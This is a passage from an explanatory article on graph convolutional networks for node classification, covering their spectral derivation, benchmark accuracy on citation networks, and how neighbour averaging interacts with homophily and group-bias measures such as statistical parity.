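# Graph convolutional networks for node classification: how they depend on graph structure and reproduce its bias

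## Node classification on graphs and the measures of group bias

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network that sorts the nodes of a graph into classes. For example, it can assign subjects to papers linked by citations, or occupations to people linked by friendships. It repeatedly averages each node's features with those of the nodes linked to it. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the architecture, which became one of the most popular graph neural networks. Engineers use graph neural networks for fraud detection, recommendation, recruitment and healthcare.

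Averaging over neighbours improves predictions when neighbours are alike in the property being predicted. But linked people are often alike in other ways, such as age, religion or home region, and a model that averages over neighbours can treat social groups differently. Measuring this effect requires some graph terminology and a few simple statistics.

### Nodes, edges and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In Cora, a standard citation network, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Kipf and Welling ignore the direction of citations, so every edge runs both ways. They store the edges in an adjacency matrix A, a table with one row and one column per paper. The entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins papers i and j, and 0 otherwise. The sum of a paper's row is its degree, the number of its neighbours. Since every edge adds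 to the degree of two papers, the average degree in Cora is about four.

Each paper also has a label, one of seven classes, and a feature vector, here 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in the paper. The task is to predict the label.

Node classification also applies to social networks. Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, drew two samples from Pokec, the most popular social network in Slovakia, each covering the two major regions of one province. One sample, Pokec-z, has 67,797 users as nodes and 882,765 links between them as edges. The features come from user profiles, and the task is to predict a user's working field, reduced to two classes. Region is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic on which predictions should not depend. Cora has no such attribute, so studies of accuracy and studies of bias mostly use different graphs.

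### Learning from a few labels

Links and features are often easy to collect, while labels take human effort. Kipf and Welling therefore trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all, or about 5 percent of Cora. They used the labels of 500 other papers to choose settings such as the number of hidden units, and measured accuracy on a further 1,000. During training, the model uses the feature vectors of all 2,708 papers and every edge. The training error is computed only on the 140 labelled papers, but unlabelled papers are still included in the averaging and so affect the representations of their neighbours.

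Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, call semi-supervised node classification transductive when the test nodes are already present in training, as in Cora, and inductive when they are new to the trained model. Dai and Wang's experiments on Pokec-z are semi-supervised, with 500 labelled users.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can show what the edges contribute to a GCN's accuracy, because it ignores them and is otherwise the same model. Each MLP layer multiplies a node's features by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. A GCN layer does the same and also averages over neighbours, so removing the averaging turns a GCN into an MLP. When Kipf and Welling removed it from both layers of their network, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 55.1 percent on Cora and from 79.0 to 71.4 percent on Pubmed, a larger citation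 network with three classes. The comparison isolates the effect of the graph only if both models use the same labelled nodes and layer sizes and are tuned equally carefully.

### Label homophily and sensitive homophily

Whether averaging helps depends on who is linked to whom. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, define two coefficients, both of them fractions of edges:

label homophily = edges joining two nodes with the same label ÷ all edges

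sensitive homophily = edges joining two nodes with the same sensitive attribute ÷ all edges

Take ten invented people. N1 to N5 live in a northern region and S1 to S5 in a southern one. N1, N2, N3, S1 and S2 have label 1, and the other five have label 0. Ten edges join them:

- within the north: N1–N2, N1–N4, N2–N5, N3–N4
- within the south: S1–S3, S1–S5, S2–S4, S3–S4
- between the regions: N3–S2, N5–S5

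Eight of the ten edges stay within a region, so sensitive homophily is 0.8. Only four (N1–N2, S3–S4, N3–S2 and N5–S5) join people with the same label, so label homophily is 0.4. With different edges among the same people, label homophily can be higher than sensitive homophily. If N1, N2 and N3 each link to S1 and S2, and N4 and N5 each link to S3, S4 and S5, all twelve edges join people with the same label and none stays within a region. Label homophily is then 1 and sensitive homophily is 0.

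Label homophily and sensitive homophily also differ in real networks. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (Loveland, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports both for a network of 403 NBA players linked through Twitter, where the label is whether a player earns more than the median salary and the sensitive attribute is nationality (US or overseas). Label homophily is 0.40 and sensitive homophily is 0.73. For Pokec-n, Dai and Wang's other Pokec sample, the values are 0.75 and 0.96.

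Sensitive homophily also depends on which attribute is treated as sensitive. *FairSample* (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95 percent of the edges in Pokec-n join users from the same region, but only 47 percent join users of the same gender. The second figure is close to the 50 percent expected if users in two equally large groups linked at random.

The chance level of sensitive homophily rises when groups are unequal in size. If one group makes up a fraction c of the nodes, random linking gives a sensitive homophily of about c² + (1 − c)². In Dai and Wang's NBA data, US players outnumber overseas players by 2.77 to 1, so chance alone gives about 0.61, and the observed 0.73 is moderately higher. In Pokec-z the chance level is about 0.54 and the observed value is above 0.95. High sensitive homophily in the NBA network is therefore much weaker evidence of segregation than the same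 value would be in a network of balanced groups.

The coefficients also depend on the version of the dataset. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, use Pokec-n downsampled to about a tenth of its users and find a label homophily of 0.589, well below the 0.75 that Loveland and colleagues report.

### Two measures of unequal prediction

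Suppose an MLP and a GCN each predict the labels of the ten people, with the following invented results.

| Person | Region | True label | MLP prediction | GCN prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N2 | north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N3 | north | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| N4 | north | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| N5 | north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S1 | south | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S2 | south | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | south | 0 | 1 | 0 |
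| S4 | south | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S5 | south | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write y for the true label, ŷ for the prediction and s for the sensitive attribute, coded 0 or 1. Dai and Wang measure bias with two quantities that most later work on graphs also uses. The statistical parity gap compares the rates at which two groups receive a positive prediction:

ΔSP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among nodes whose true label is positive:

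ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |

The GCN predicts label 1 for four of the five northerners and one of the five southerners, so its ΔSP is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Among people whose true label is 1, it correctly labels all three northerners and one of the two southerners, so its ΔEO is 100 − 50 = 50 points. The MLP has a ΔSP of 20 points and a ΔEO of about 17. The GCN is more accurate, though, with eight correct predictions to the MLP's six.

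Both measures are absolute values, so they don't show which group has the higher rate. A model that predicts the same class for everyone has a ΔSP of zero, even if its predictions are useless. In one comparison by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, the GCN gave every NBA player in the test set the majority label, so both gaps were 0.00, with 61 percent accuracy. The measures are also unstable when groups are small. Dai and Wang test on about half of the NBA players, including about 50 from overseas, so changing one prediction in that group moves its rate of positive predictions by about two percentage points. Each prediction that counts toward ΔEO has a larger effect, because ΔEO uses only the players with positive labels.

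### The label gap

Groups can differ in their true labels before anyone trains a model. The label gap measures that difference:

label gap = | P(y = 1 | s = 0) − P(y = 1 | s = 1) |

The label gap among the ten people is 60 − 40 = 20 points. A perfect classifier has ŷ = y for every node, so its ΔSP equals the label gap, which is 20 points here. Its ΔEO is zero because it finds every positive case in both regions.

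A classifier can therefore reach a ΔSP of zero only by making mistakes, unless the label gap is zero. The smallest possible share of mistakes equals the label gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of the nodes. For the ten people, that is 20 percent of one half, or one wrong prediction in ten. This is the simplest form of the trade-off between accuracy and statistical parity, which Cong and colleagues call well recognised.

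The dataset tables of Dai and Wang and of Cong and colleagues omit the label gap, the difference between the two groups' shares of positive labels. It equals |r| × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), where r is the correlation between label and attribute, p is the share of positive labels and q is the share of nodes in one group. The values that Pérez-Peralta and colleagues list for their downsampled data give a gap of about 3 percentage points for each of the two Pokec samples and for the NBA network. On Pokec-z, a classifier could in principle close a gap of that size while losing little more than one percentage point of accuracy.

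Whether a classifier should close the gap between groups is disputed. A classifier that predicts every label correctly still fails statistical parity by the full difference in label rates between the groups. Loveland and colleagues note that ΔSP does not consider whether a person qualifies for the outcome. ΔEO does, because it counts only people labelled as qualified, but this makes it dependent on the accuracy of the labels. If institutions have kept a group out of some position because of who its members are, records of who held the position will mark many capable people as unqualified. Loveland and colleagues therefore treat the two measures as complementary. Cong and colleagues support statistical parity by noting that it is close to the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns practices that fall more heavily on one group whatever their intent. On Pokec, the label is a user's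 working field and neither class is obviously a benefit, so a gap shows that predictions depend on region but not that anyone is worse off.

### Reproducing a gap and amplifying it

If a model's ΔSP matches the label gap and the same group has the higher rate in both, the model reproduces a disparity already in the data. A model amplifies the disparity when the gap in its predictions is larger than a baseline, and researchers use two different baselines.

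In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) study machine-learning models in general. They say a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than expected from the training data. A node classifier does this when its ΔSP is larger than the label gap. Dai and Wang instead use an MLP trained on the same labelled nodes as the baseline, and attribute the difference in ΔSP between the GCN and the MLP to the graph.

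A claim that a GCN amplifies bias needs to name its baseline, because the result can depend on whether the GCN's gap is compared with the label gap or the MLP's gap. In the table above, the GCN amplifies bias by either comparison, since its gap is 60 points and the other two are both 20. But suppose the MLP had predicted label 1 for two people in each region, and the GCN had classified all ten people correctly. The GCN's gap would then be 20 points, which is larger than the MLP's gap of zero but equal to the label gap. The GCN would therefore amplify bias relative to the MLP while only reproducing the bias in the labels.

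In Dai and Wang's results for Pokec-z, the MLP has a ΔSP of 3.8 points and the GCN has one of 9.9. The GCN is also more accurate, at 70.2 percent against 65.3, but the label gap suggests that its larger ΔSP does not come from tracking a real difference between the regions more closely. If the label gap is about 3 points in the full sample, as it is in the smaller one, a closer fit to the labels would have pulled the GCN's ΔSP down towards 3 points.

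## How a graph convolutional layer works

Unlike an MLP layer, a GCN layer averages each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors. The average is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the nodes' degrees and stay fixed during training. Kipf and Welling derived this rule by simplifying an older, more general method of filtering signals on graphs. Each simplification reduced computation or made the model more stable, but most also removed a capability of the general method.

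### Frequencies on a graph

An example graph has six nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a single edge joins node 3 to node 4. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the other four have degree 2.

A signal is a list of numbers, one per node. In a citation network it could record which papers contain a certain word, so the 1,433 features in Cora are 1,433 signals. The normalised graph Laplacian L is a matrix that compares each node's number with those of its neighbours:

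L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

(Lx)_i = x_i − Σ_j x_j / √(d_i d_j), with the sum running over the neighbours j of node i

Here x is the signal, A is the adjacency matrix, D is the diagonal matrix of degrees d_i, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged.

The eigenvectors of L are the signals that L only rescales, each by its eigenvalue λ, which lies between 0 and 2. A graph with N nodes has N eigenvectors. For an eigenvector u of length one, λ equals the sum of (u_i/√d_i − u_j/√d_j)² over all edges. A small eigenvalue therefore belongs to a signal that hardly changes from a node to its neighbours, and a large one to a signal that often changes sign between neighbours. The six-node graph has the eigenvalues 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.63. The eigenvector for 0.20 is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so it changes sign only along the edge between nodes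 3 and 4. The eigenvector for 1.63 changes sign along five of the seven edges.

Any signal is a sum of the eigenvectors in suitable amounts, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Hammond, Vandergheynst and Gribonval (2009), in *Wavelets on Graphs via Spectral Graph Theory*, define the list of amounts as the graph Fourier transform of the signal. To filter a signal is to change the amounts:

g ⋆ x = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x

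The columns of U are the eigenvectors, and Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. Multiplying x by Uᵀ gives the amount of each eigenvector in x, g(Λ) scales each amount by the filter's factor for that eigenvalue, and multiplying by U adds the scaled eigenvectors together. On the six-node graph, a filter that keeps the components with eigenvalues 0 and 0.20 and deletes the other four would remove most of the differences inside each triangle and keep the difference between the triangles.

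On a graph, this operation takes the place of the convolution in image-recognition networks, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and applies the same weights at every position. A filter cannot slide across a graph in this way, because a graph has no left or right and its nodes have no fixed number of neighbours. On a regular grid, however, sliding a filter has the same effect as scaling frequencies, and frequencies can also be scaled on a graph.

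### From free filters to polynomials

The most general filter has one learned number for every eigenvector. For Cora that means 2,708 numbers per filter, far more than 140 labelled papers can determine. The filter is also not local, because the output at one node can depend on every other node. Hammond and colleagues note that standard routines for finding all the eigenvectors take time proportional to N³, which limits the method to graphs of a few thousand nodes. *Geometric deep learning on graphs and manifolds using mixture model CNNs* (2016) notes that a filter trained on one graph does not carry over to another, because the learned numbers refer to the eigenvectors of the first graph.

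A polynomial in the eigenvalues removes all of these problems at once. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, built a neural network, now known as ChebNet, from filters of this kind. They took the approximation from Hammond and colleagues, who had used it to compute wavelets, and made its coefficients learnable. In Kipf and Welling's notation the filter is

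g ⋆ x ≈ Σ_k θ_k T_k(L̃) x, for k = 0, 1, …, K, with L̃ = (2/λ_max) L − I

The θ_k are K + 1 learned coefficients, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L. The T_k are Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T_0(x) = 1, T_1(x) = x and T_k(x) = 2x T_{k−1}(x) − T_{k−2}(x) for k ≥ 2. Rescaling L to L̃ puts its eigenvalues between −1 and 1, where every Chebyshev polynomial also stays between −1 and 1.

The formula can be written without the eigenvectors because U Λ^k Uᵀ = L^k. A program multiplies the signal by L̃ up to K times instead of computing U. L has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and where two nodes share an edge, so the number of operations is proportional to K times the number of edges.

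The filter also becomes local. The entry of L² for nodes m and n is a sum of products L_mk L_kn, and a product is nonzero only if k is equal or adjacent to each of m and n. If m and n are more than two edges apart, no such k exists, so the entry is zero. Hammond and colleagues prove that, in general, the entry of L^s is zero for any two nodes more than s edges apart. A polynomial of order K therefore combines information from nodes at most K hops (edges) away.

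A small K limits the filter to a smooth curve with few bends, which cannot cut off sharply between one frequency and the next. A polynomial of degree n − 1, by contrast, can reproduce any filter exactly on a graph with n distinct eigenvalues, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. In practice, the loss from using a small K seems modest. Defferrard and colleagues classified images of handwritten digits with 99.14 percent accuracy, against 99.33 percent for an ordinary image network of the same shape.

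### Cutting the polynomial to first order

Kipf and Welling set K = 1, which leaves two coefficients, and approximate λ_max by 2, so that L̃ becomes L − I:

g ⋆ x ≈ θ_0 x + θ_1 (L − I) x = θ_0 x − θ_1 D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) x

Approximating λ_max as 2 is harmless because the learned weights can compensate for the difference in scale. The eigenvalue reaches 2 only if some connected part of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two sets and every edge runs between the sets. In the six-node graph it is 1.63.

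Setting K = 1 matters more because it limits each filter to a linear function of λ and to direct neighbours. Kipf and Welling expected to make up for this by stacking layers with a non-linear function between them. They also expected the simpler filter to overfit less on graphs where some nodes have many more neighbours than others.

Stacking first-order layers does not fully recover the reach of a high K. *Return of ChebNet* (Hariri, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rings of nodes in which information had to travel from one node to a distant one. ChebNet with a high K managed this on rings of up to 50 nodes, far larger than an ordinary GCN could handle. But a high K also makes training unstable, which Hariri and colleagues trace to how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. With random initial weights, and plain powers of L in place of Chebyshev polynomials,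 the average squared strength of that response at eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2K). At λ = 1.5 this sum is 2.25 for K = 1 and about 102 for K = 5.

The next step ties the two coefficients together. Kipf and Welling set θ = θ_0 = −θ_1, which gives

g ⋆ x ≈ θ (I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)) x

A graph convolutional layer uses one free coefficient instead of two, to reduce overfitting and the number of matrix multiplications per layer. With two coefficients, the layer could add the neighbours' values to a node's own, ignore them, or subtract them, but with one it always adds them. Subtraction is useful when linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, because the difference between a node and its neighbours is then informative.

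Graph filter theory gives no particular reason to set θ_0 = −θ_1. Jiang, Wang and colleagues are right that the reasons for this choice were practical, but they go too far in concluding from it that a GCN is not a first-order Chebyshev model, since that model allows this setting of its two coefficients.

### The renormalisation trick

The matrix I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) multiplies the component at eigenvalue λ by 2 − λ, a factor between 0 and 2. Stacked layers repeat the multiplication, so ten layers multiply the component at λ = 0 by 1,024 and nearly erase the components close to λ = 2. To keep the numbers in a workable range, Kipf and Welling add an edge from every node to itself, a self-loop, and only then normalise:

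Ã = A + I

D̃ = the diagonal matrix with entries d_i + 1

Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2)

Kipf and Welling call this replacement the renormalisation trick. The resulting matrix Â is the propagation matrix of a GCN. Its largest eigenvalue is 1, so repeatedly multiplying by it cannot make values grow without bound.

Self-loops also help suppress the high frequencies. With L̂ = I − Â, the Laplacian of the graph with self-loops, Â multiplies the component at each eigenvalue λ̂ of L̂ by 1 − λ̂. If λ̂ could reach 2, the factor would be −1, and the fastest-changing component would pass through at full strength with its sign reversed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, prove that adding self-loops always lowers the largest eigenvalue. On Cora it falls from 2 to about 1.5, where the factor is −0.5, or 0.25 after two layers. *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning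 via Graph Filtering* (2019) explains the trick's success in the same way. In the six-node graph, the largest eigenvalue falls from 1.63 to 1.19. Two multiplications by Â then keep 74 percent of the component that separates the two triangles and less than 4 percent of every faster-changing one. Â therefore acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and suppresses fast ones.

Besides changing the scale, the trick reduces a node's share in its own representation. Without the trick, a node's own value has weight 1 and each neighbour's has weight 1/√(d_i d_j). In a graph where every node has degree d, the neighbours' weights add up to 1, so the node supplies half of the total weight however many neighbours it has. With it, the node supplies 1/(d + 1), which is 1 percent for a node with 99 neighbours. In the six-node graph, node 1's share falls from 52 to 35 percent and node 3's from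 47 to 23 percent.

Self-loops do not always help a node keep its own features. *The Self-Loop Paradox* (2023) examines two-step walks, the paths along which two layers combine information. In the six-node graph without self-loops, two of the five such walks from node 1 return to it. With self-loops, three of ten return, so the share drops from 40 to 30 percent. The paper proves the same effect for a standard type of random graph and predicts that two-layer models should do better without self-loops. That pattern appeared in only 13 of 23 datasets. On the three citation networks that Kipf and Welling used, the renormalised version, which has self-loops, was more accurate than the same model without them.

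### The rule for a whole layer and for one node

Real nodes have many features, so a layer processes a table H with one row per node and one column per feature. The rule is

H(l+1) = σ(Â H(l) W(l))

where l is the number of the layer, H(0) is the feature table X, W(l) is the learned weight matrix of layer l, and σ is a non-linear function. Kipf and Welling use ReLU in the hidden layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Reading off one row of this equation gives the new vector of node i:

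h_i(l+1) = σ( Σ_j h_j(l) W(l) / √((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)) ), with j running over node i and its neighbours

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) presents this rule as one case of a general scheme called message passing. In a GCN, each neighbour's message is its vector times a fixed weight, and the node adds up the messages and updates its own vector. The formula contains no eigenvectors, so a trained GCN can run on any graph whose nodes have the same features.

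In the six-node graph, node 1 and its neighbour node 2 have degree 2, and node 3 has degree 3. Node 1 therefore gives itself and node 2 a weight of 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3 each, and node 3 a weight of 1/√(3 × 4) = 0.289. Node 3 gives nodes 1 and 2 a weight of 0.289 each, and itself and node 4 a weight of 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 each, so its own features count for less than those of node 1 or node 2. Nodes 1 and 2 have the same neighbours once self-loops are included, and the same weights, so their representations are identical after one layer, however different their features were.

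The weights of a node need not add up to 1. They add up to 0.955 for node 1 and 1.077 for node 3, so a GCN's output is only loosely an average. A true average, with weight 1/(d_i + 1) for every term, would lose some information about degree. If every node had the single feature 1, a true average would return 1 everywhere, whereas a GCN returns a larger number for node 3 than for node 1 because their degrees differ. This matters greatly on the Telegram dataset, where Jiang, Wang and colleagues set every feature to 1 and trained a graph network under different weightings. True averaging over neighbours gave 38 percent accuracy, the same as an MLP with no useful input, while the GCN's weighting gave 93 percent.

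### Why K layers reach K hops

One layer combines a node with its direct neighbours. By the next layer, those neighbours already contain information from their own neighbours, so each layer extends the reach by one hop. Self-loops keep nearer nodes included. Without them, two layers would combine only nodes at the end of two-step walks. *Demystifying MPNNs* (2025) shows that with self-loops, K layers gather information from the node itself and all nodes within K hops.

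The entries of Â and Â² give the exact weights when the layers have no non-linear function between them:

| Receiving node | Layers | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.289 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | two | 0.306 | 0.306 | 0.265 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | one | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | two | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.292 | 0.125 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

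Node 1 first receives information from the other triangle at the second layer, through node 3 and with a small weight. Nodes 5 and 6 are three hops from node 1, so their information would reach it only after a third layer, with a weight of 0.021 each.

Wu and colleagues turned this linear version into a model called the Simple Graph Convolution, which computes Â^K X once and trains a linear classifier on the result. Its accuracy was close to that of a GCN on many tasks, which suggests that most of a GCN's benefit comes from the fixed mixing of neighbours' features rather than from the non-linear function.

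### Smoothing, filtering or message passing

Researchers disagree about why this mixing helps. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) shows that multiplying by Â is a form of Laplacian smoothing, which moves each point towards the average of its neighbours. Nodes in the same cluster tend to have many edges between them, so smoothing makes their features alike and the nodes easier to classify. Wu and colleagues describe the same operation as a low-pass filter. Jiang, Wang and colleagues reject the filter account. They argue that the eigenvectors of a general graph are not true frequencies, because a graph has no counterpart to shifting a signal along a line, and that a GCN succeeds simply by combining each node with its direct neighbours.

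They also argue that a smaller largest eigenvalue does not prove that a GCN suppresses fast changes, because that would require showing how Â scales each component. The factor 1 − λ̂ gives that scaling, but for the eigenvectors of the graph with self-loops, which generally differ from the eigenvectors of L when degrees vary. With that qualification, the spectral and message-passing accounts describe the same arithmetic, and a GCN never computes an eigenvector. Message passing is more useful for tracing what a node receives from a given neighbour.

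Because of the mixing, a GCN's representations carry information about a node's position in the network even before training. Kipf and Welling showed this by running a three-layer GCN with random weights on a well-known network of friendships among 34 members of a karate club, giving the nodes no features except their identity. The resulting representations already reflected the communities in the club. Kipf and Welling judged them comparable to those of DeepWalk, a method that has to be trained on random walks through the graph.

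### The two-layer classifier

For node classification, Kipf and Welling use two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W(0)) W(1))

Softmax turns each node's final numbers into positive probabilities, one per class, that add up to 1. On Cora, W(0) maps 1,433 features to 16 hidden units and W(1) maps those 16 to the seven classes, which makes 23,040 weights regardless of how many papers the graph contains.

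Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the labelled nodes:

loss = − Σ_i Σ_f Y_if ln Z_if, with i running over the labelled nodes and f over the classes

Y_if is 1 if node i belongs to class f and 0 otherwise, so each labelled node contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its true class. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and an even guess among seven classes adds 1.95.

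Many earlier methods added a penalty to the loss whenever linked nodes received different outputs. Kipf and Welling left the penalty out because it assumes that linked nodes share labels, while edges may carry other information. Their layer partly reintroduces this assumption. All entries of Â are positive or zero, so every layer pulls linked nodes towards each other, and the learned weights cannot prevent this for particular edges.

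Kipf and Welling trained with Adam, a form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.01 for at most 200 passes over the data. They stopped earlier if the loss on the validation nodes had not fallen for ten consecutive passes. To limit overfitting, they used dropout, which sets a random half of the inputs to each layer to zero during training, and a small penalty on large weights in the first layer. They chose these values on Cora and reused them for the other two citation networks. Training took four seconds on Cora and 38 seconds on Pubmed.

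Li and colleagues object to the stopping rule because it relies on the validation labels, which outnumber the training labels by more than three to one. Accuracy drops considerably without the validation labels, so the claim that a GCN learns from 20 labels per class needs qualifying.

Each pass takes time and memory proportional to the number of edges. The program computes Â once, before training, and stores only its nonzero entries, which for Cora are about 13,600 of the table's 7.3 million. Multiplying by Â then takes one step for each feature at each nonzero entry, while a method that used the eigenvectors would need a full table.

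### Learned weights in two successors

GraphSAGE and graph attention networks relax the fixed treatment of neighbours in different ways. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) designed GraphSAGE for large graphs that gain new nodes, and described it in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. It samples each node's neighbours at random, for example 25 at one step and 10 at the next, which limits the computation per node. It then combines the sampled neighbours' vectors, for example by averaging them, or by passing each through a small neural network and taking the largest value of each feature. GraphSAGE concatenates the result with the node's own vector before multiplying by the weight matrix, so a node's own features and those of its neighbours have separate learned weights. Kipf and Welling had ruled this out by tying θ_0 to θ_1. Hamilton and colleagues found that the separation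 improved accuracy significantly. Averaging the node together with its neighbours instead gives almost exactly a GCN.

Graph attention networks make the weight of each neighbour depend on the features of both nodes. In *Graph Attention Networks*, Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) use a small learned function to compute a score for each edge from the two nodes' transformed vectors. A softmax then turns the scores around a node into positive weights that add up to 1. In the six-node graph, a GCN fixes the weight of node 4 for node 3 at 0.25, while an attention network could lower it if node 4's features seemed unhelpful. Both need a similar amount of computation. *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021) proves that the original design is limited because it ranks possible neighbours in the same order for every node, and proposes a corrected version that performed better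 on 12 benchmarks.

### The limits that Kipf and Welling state

Kipf and Welling list several limits of their model, most of which follow from its derivation. Because the filter is first-order, a prediction from a K-layer model depends only on the part of the graph within K hops of the node. Li and colleagues observe that when only a few nodes have labels, two layers do not spread label information far enough, and a GCN's accuracy falls faster than that of a simple method that passes labels along the edges.

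The model also assumes that edges are undirected and have no features of their own, because it defines L through a symmetric adjacency matrix. Kipf and Welling therefore ignore who cites whom. For NELL, a large database of facts, they worked around this limit by turning each relation between two entities into a pair of extra nodes, one attached to each entity, which increased the graph from 9,891 nodes to 65,755. *Edge Directionality Improves Learning on Heterophilic Graphs* (2023) instead uses separate sums for incoming and outgoing edges. This brought gains of 10 to 15 percent on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes mostly have different labels, but almost none on graphs where linked nodes mostly share a label.

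The layer also assumes that a node's link to itself matters as much as its links to other nodes. Kipf and Welling suggest replacing A + I with A + cI and learning c from the data, but leave this for future work. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (2022) later varied c by hand. On the two heterophilic datasets tested, the best values lay between −1 and −0.5. A negative c gives a node's own features the opposite sign to its neighbours' features, so the layer again computes a difference between them, which the single shared parameter had prevented.

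Kipf and Welling trained on the whole graph at once, so memory use grows with the size of the dataset. Splitting the nodes into batches helps less than it does for an MLP, because an exact calculation for a batch needs every node within K hops of it.

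## When the neighbours help and when they mislead

A GCN mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, whether or not the neighbours resemble it. This mixing sharply raised accuracy on the citation networks used in the original tests, but on some other graphs it lowers accuracy below that of an MLP.

### The original results

Kipf and Welling tested their model on Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, with 20 labelled papers per class. Citeseer is a network of 3,327 papers in six classes. To compare ways of using the graph, they changed the propagation rule in both layers and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The table gives the percentage of test papers classified correctly, averaged over 100 training runs with different random starting weights.

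| Rule in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev filter, K = 3 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev filter, K = 2 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| First order, two coefficients | 68.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| First order, one coefficient | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Neighbours only | 68.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| GCN (renormalisation trick) | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| MLP (no graph) | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |

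Using the graph adds 23.8 percentage points of accuracy on Citeseer, 26.4 on Cora and 7.6 on Pubmed. The six rules that use the edges differ by little more than two points on Citeseer and Cora and by about five on Pubmed, so the choice of rule matters less than using the edges at all. Even the "neighbours only" rule, which leaves out a node's own features in each layer, comes within 1.6 points of the GCN on all three datasets.

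Edges without features are also less accurate than a GCN. Label propagation, which passes known labels along the edges and ignores the words in the papers, reached 45.3 percent on Citeseer, 68.0 on Cora and 63.0 on Pubmed. On Citeseer, words alone and links alone each give about 46 percent, while a GCN that combines them gives 70.

All 100 runs used the same labelled papers, so their average doesn't show how much accuracy depends on which papers are labelled. Kipf and Welling also drew ten random splits of the same size. Across these splits, the GCN's accuracy averaged 67.9 percent on Citeseer, 80.1 on Cora and 78.9 on Pubmed, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.7. The drops from the fixed split are small compared with the GCN's lead over the MLP. On NELL, the database of facts, training used one label per class, and accuracy fell from 66.0 to 58.4 percent.

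The GCN's lead over the MLP shrinks when labels are plentiful. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020) trained both models on 48 percent of the nodes. The GCN was ahead by 12.5 points on Cora, 4.3 on Citeseer and only 0.7 on Pubmed. With thousands of labelled papers, an MLP can probably learn which words indicate which subject, so it needs the neighbours' words less.

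### Two classes and one noisy feature

A small model shows why averaging helps and when it stops helping. Suppose each node has one number as its feature, equal to μ plus random noise in class A and −μ plus random noise in class B, where the noise has variance σ². A classifier that ignores the graph assigns a node to A if its number is positive.

Now replace each node's number with the average over its d neighbours, of which a fraction h belong to the node's own class. For a node in class A, the average centres on

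hμ − (1 − h)μ = (2h − 1)μ

and for a node in class B on −(2h − 1)μ. The distance between the two class means shrinks from 2μ to 2μ|2h − 1|, because neighbours from the other class cancel part of the signal. The noise variance also shrinks, from σ² to σ²/d, because independent errors partly cancel in an average. Accuracy depends on the distance between the means relative to the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging multiplies the square of that ratio by

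(2h − 1)² d

so it improves the separation when (2h − 1)²d is greater than 1.

Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, prove the same condition for a random graph with two classes, in the form d > (p + q)²/(p − q)². Here p is the probability of an edge between two nodes of the same class, and q is the probability of an edge between nodes of different classes. Substituting h = p/(p + q) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The arithmetic holds for any division of the nodes into two groups, such as by region or gender.

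With ten neighbours and μ = σ, the classifier without the graph is right 84.1 percent of the time. Averaging changes this as follows.

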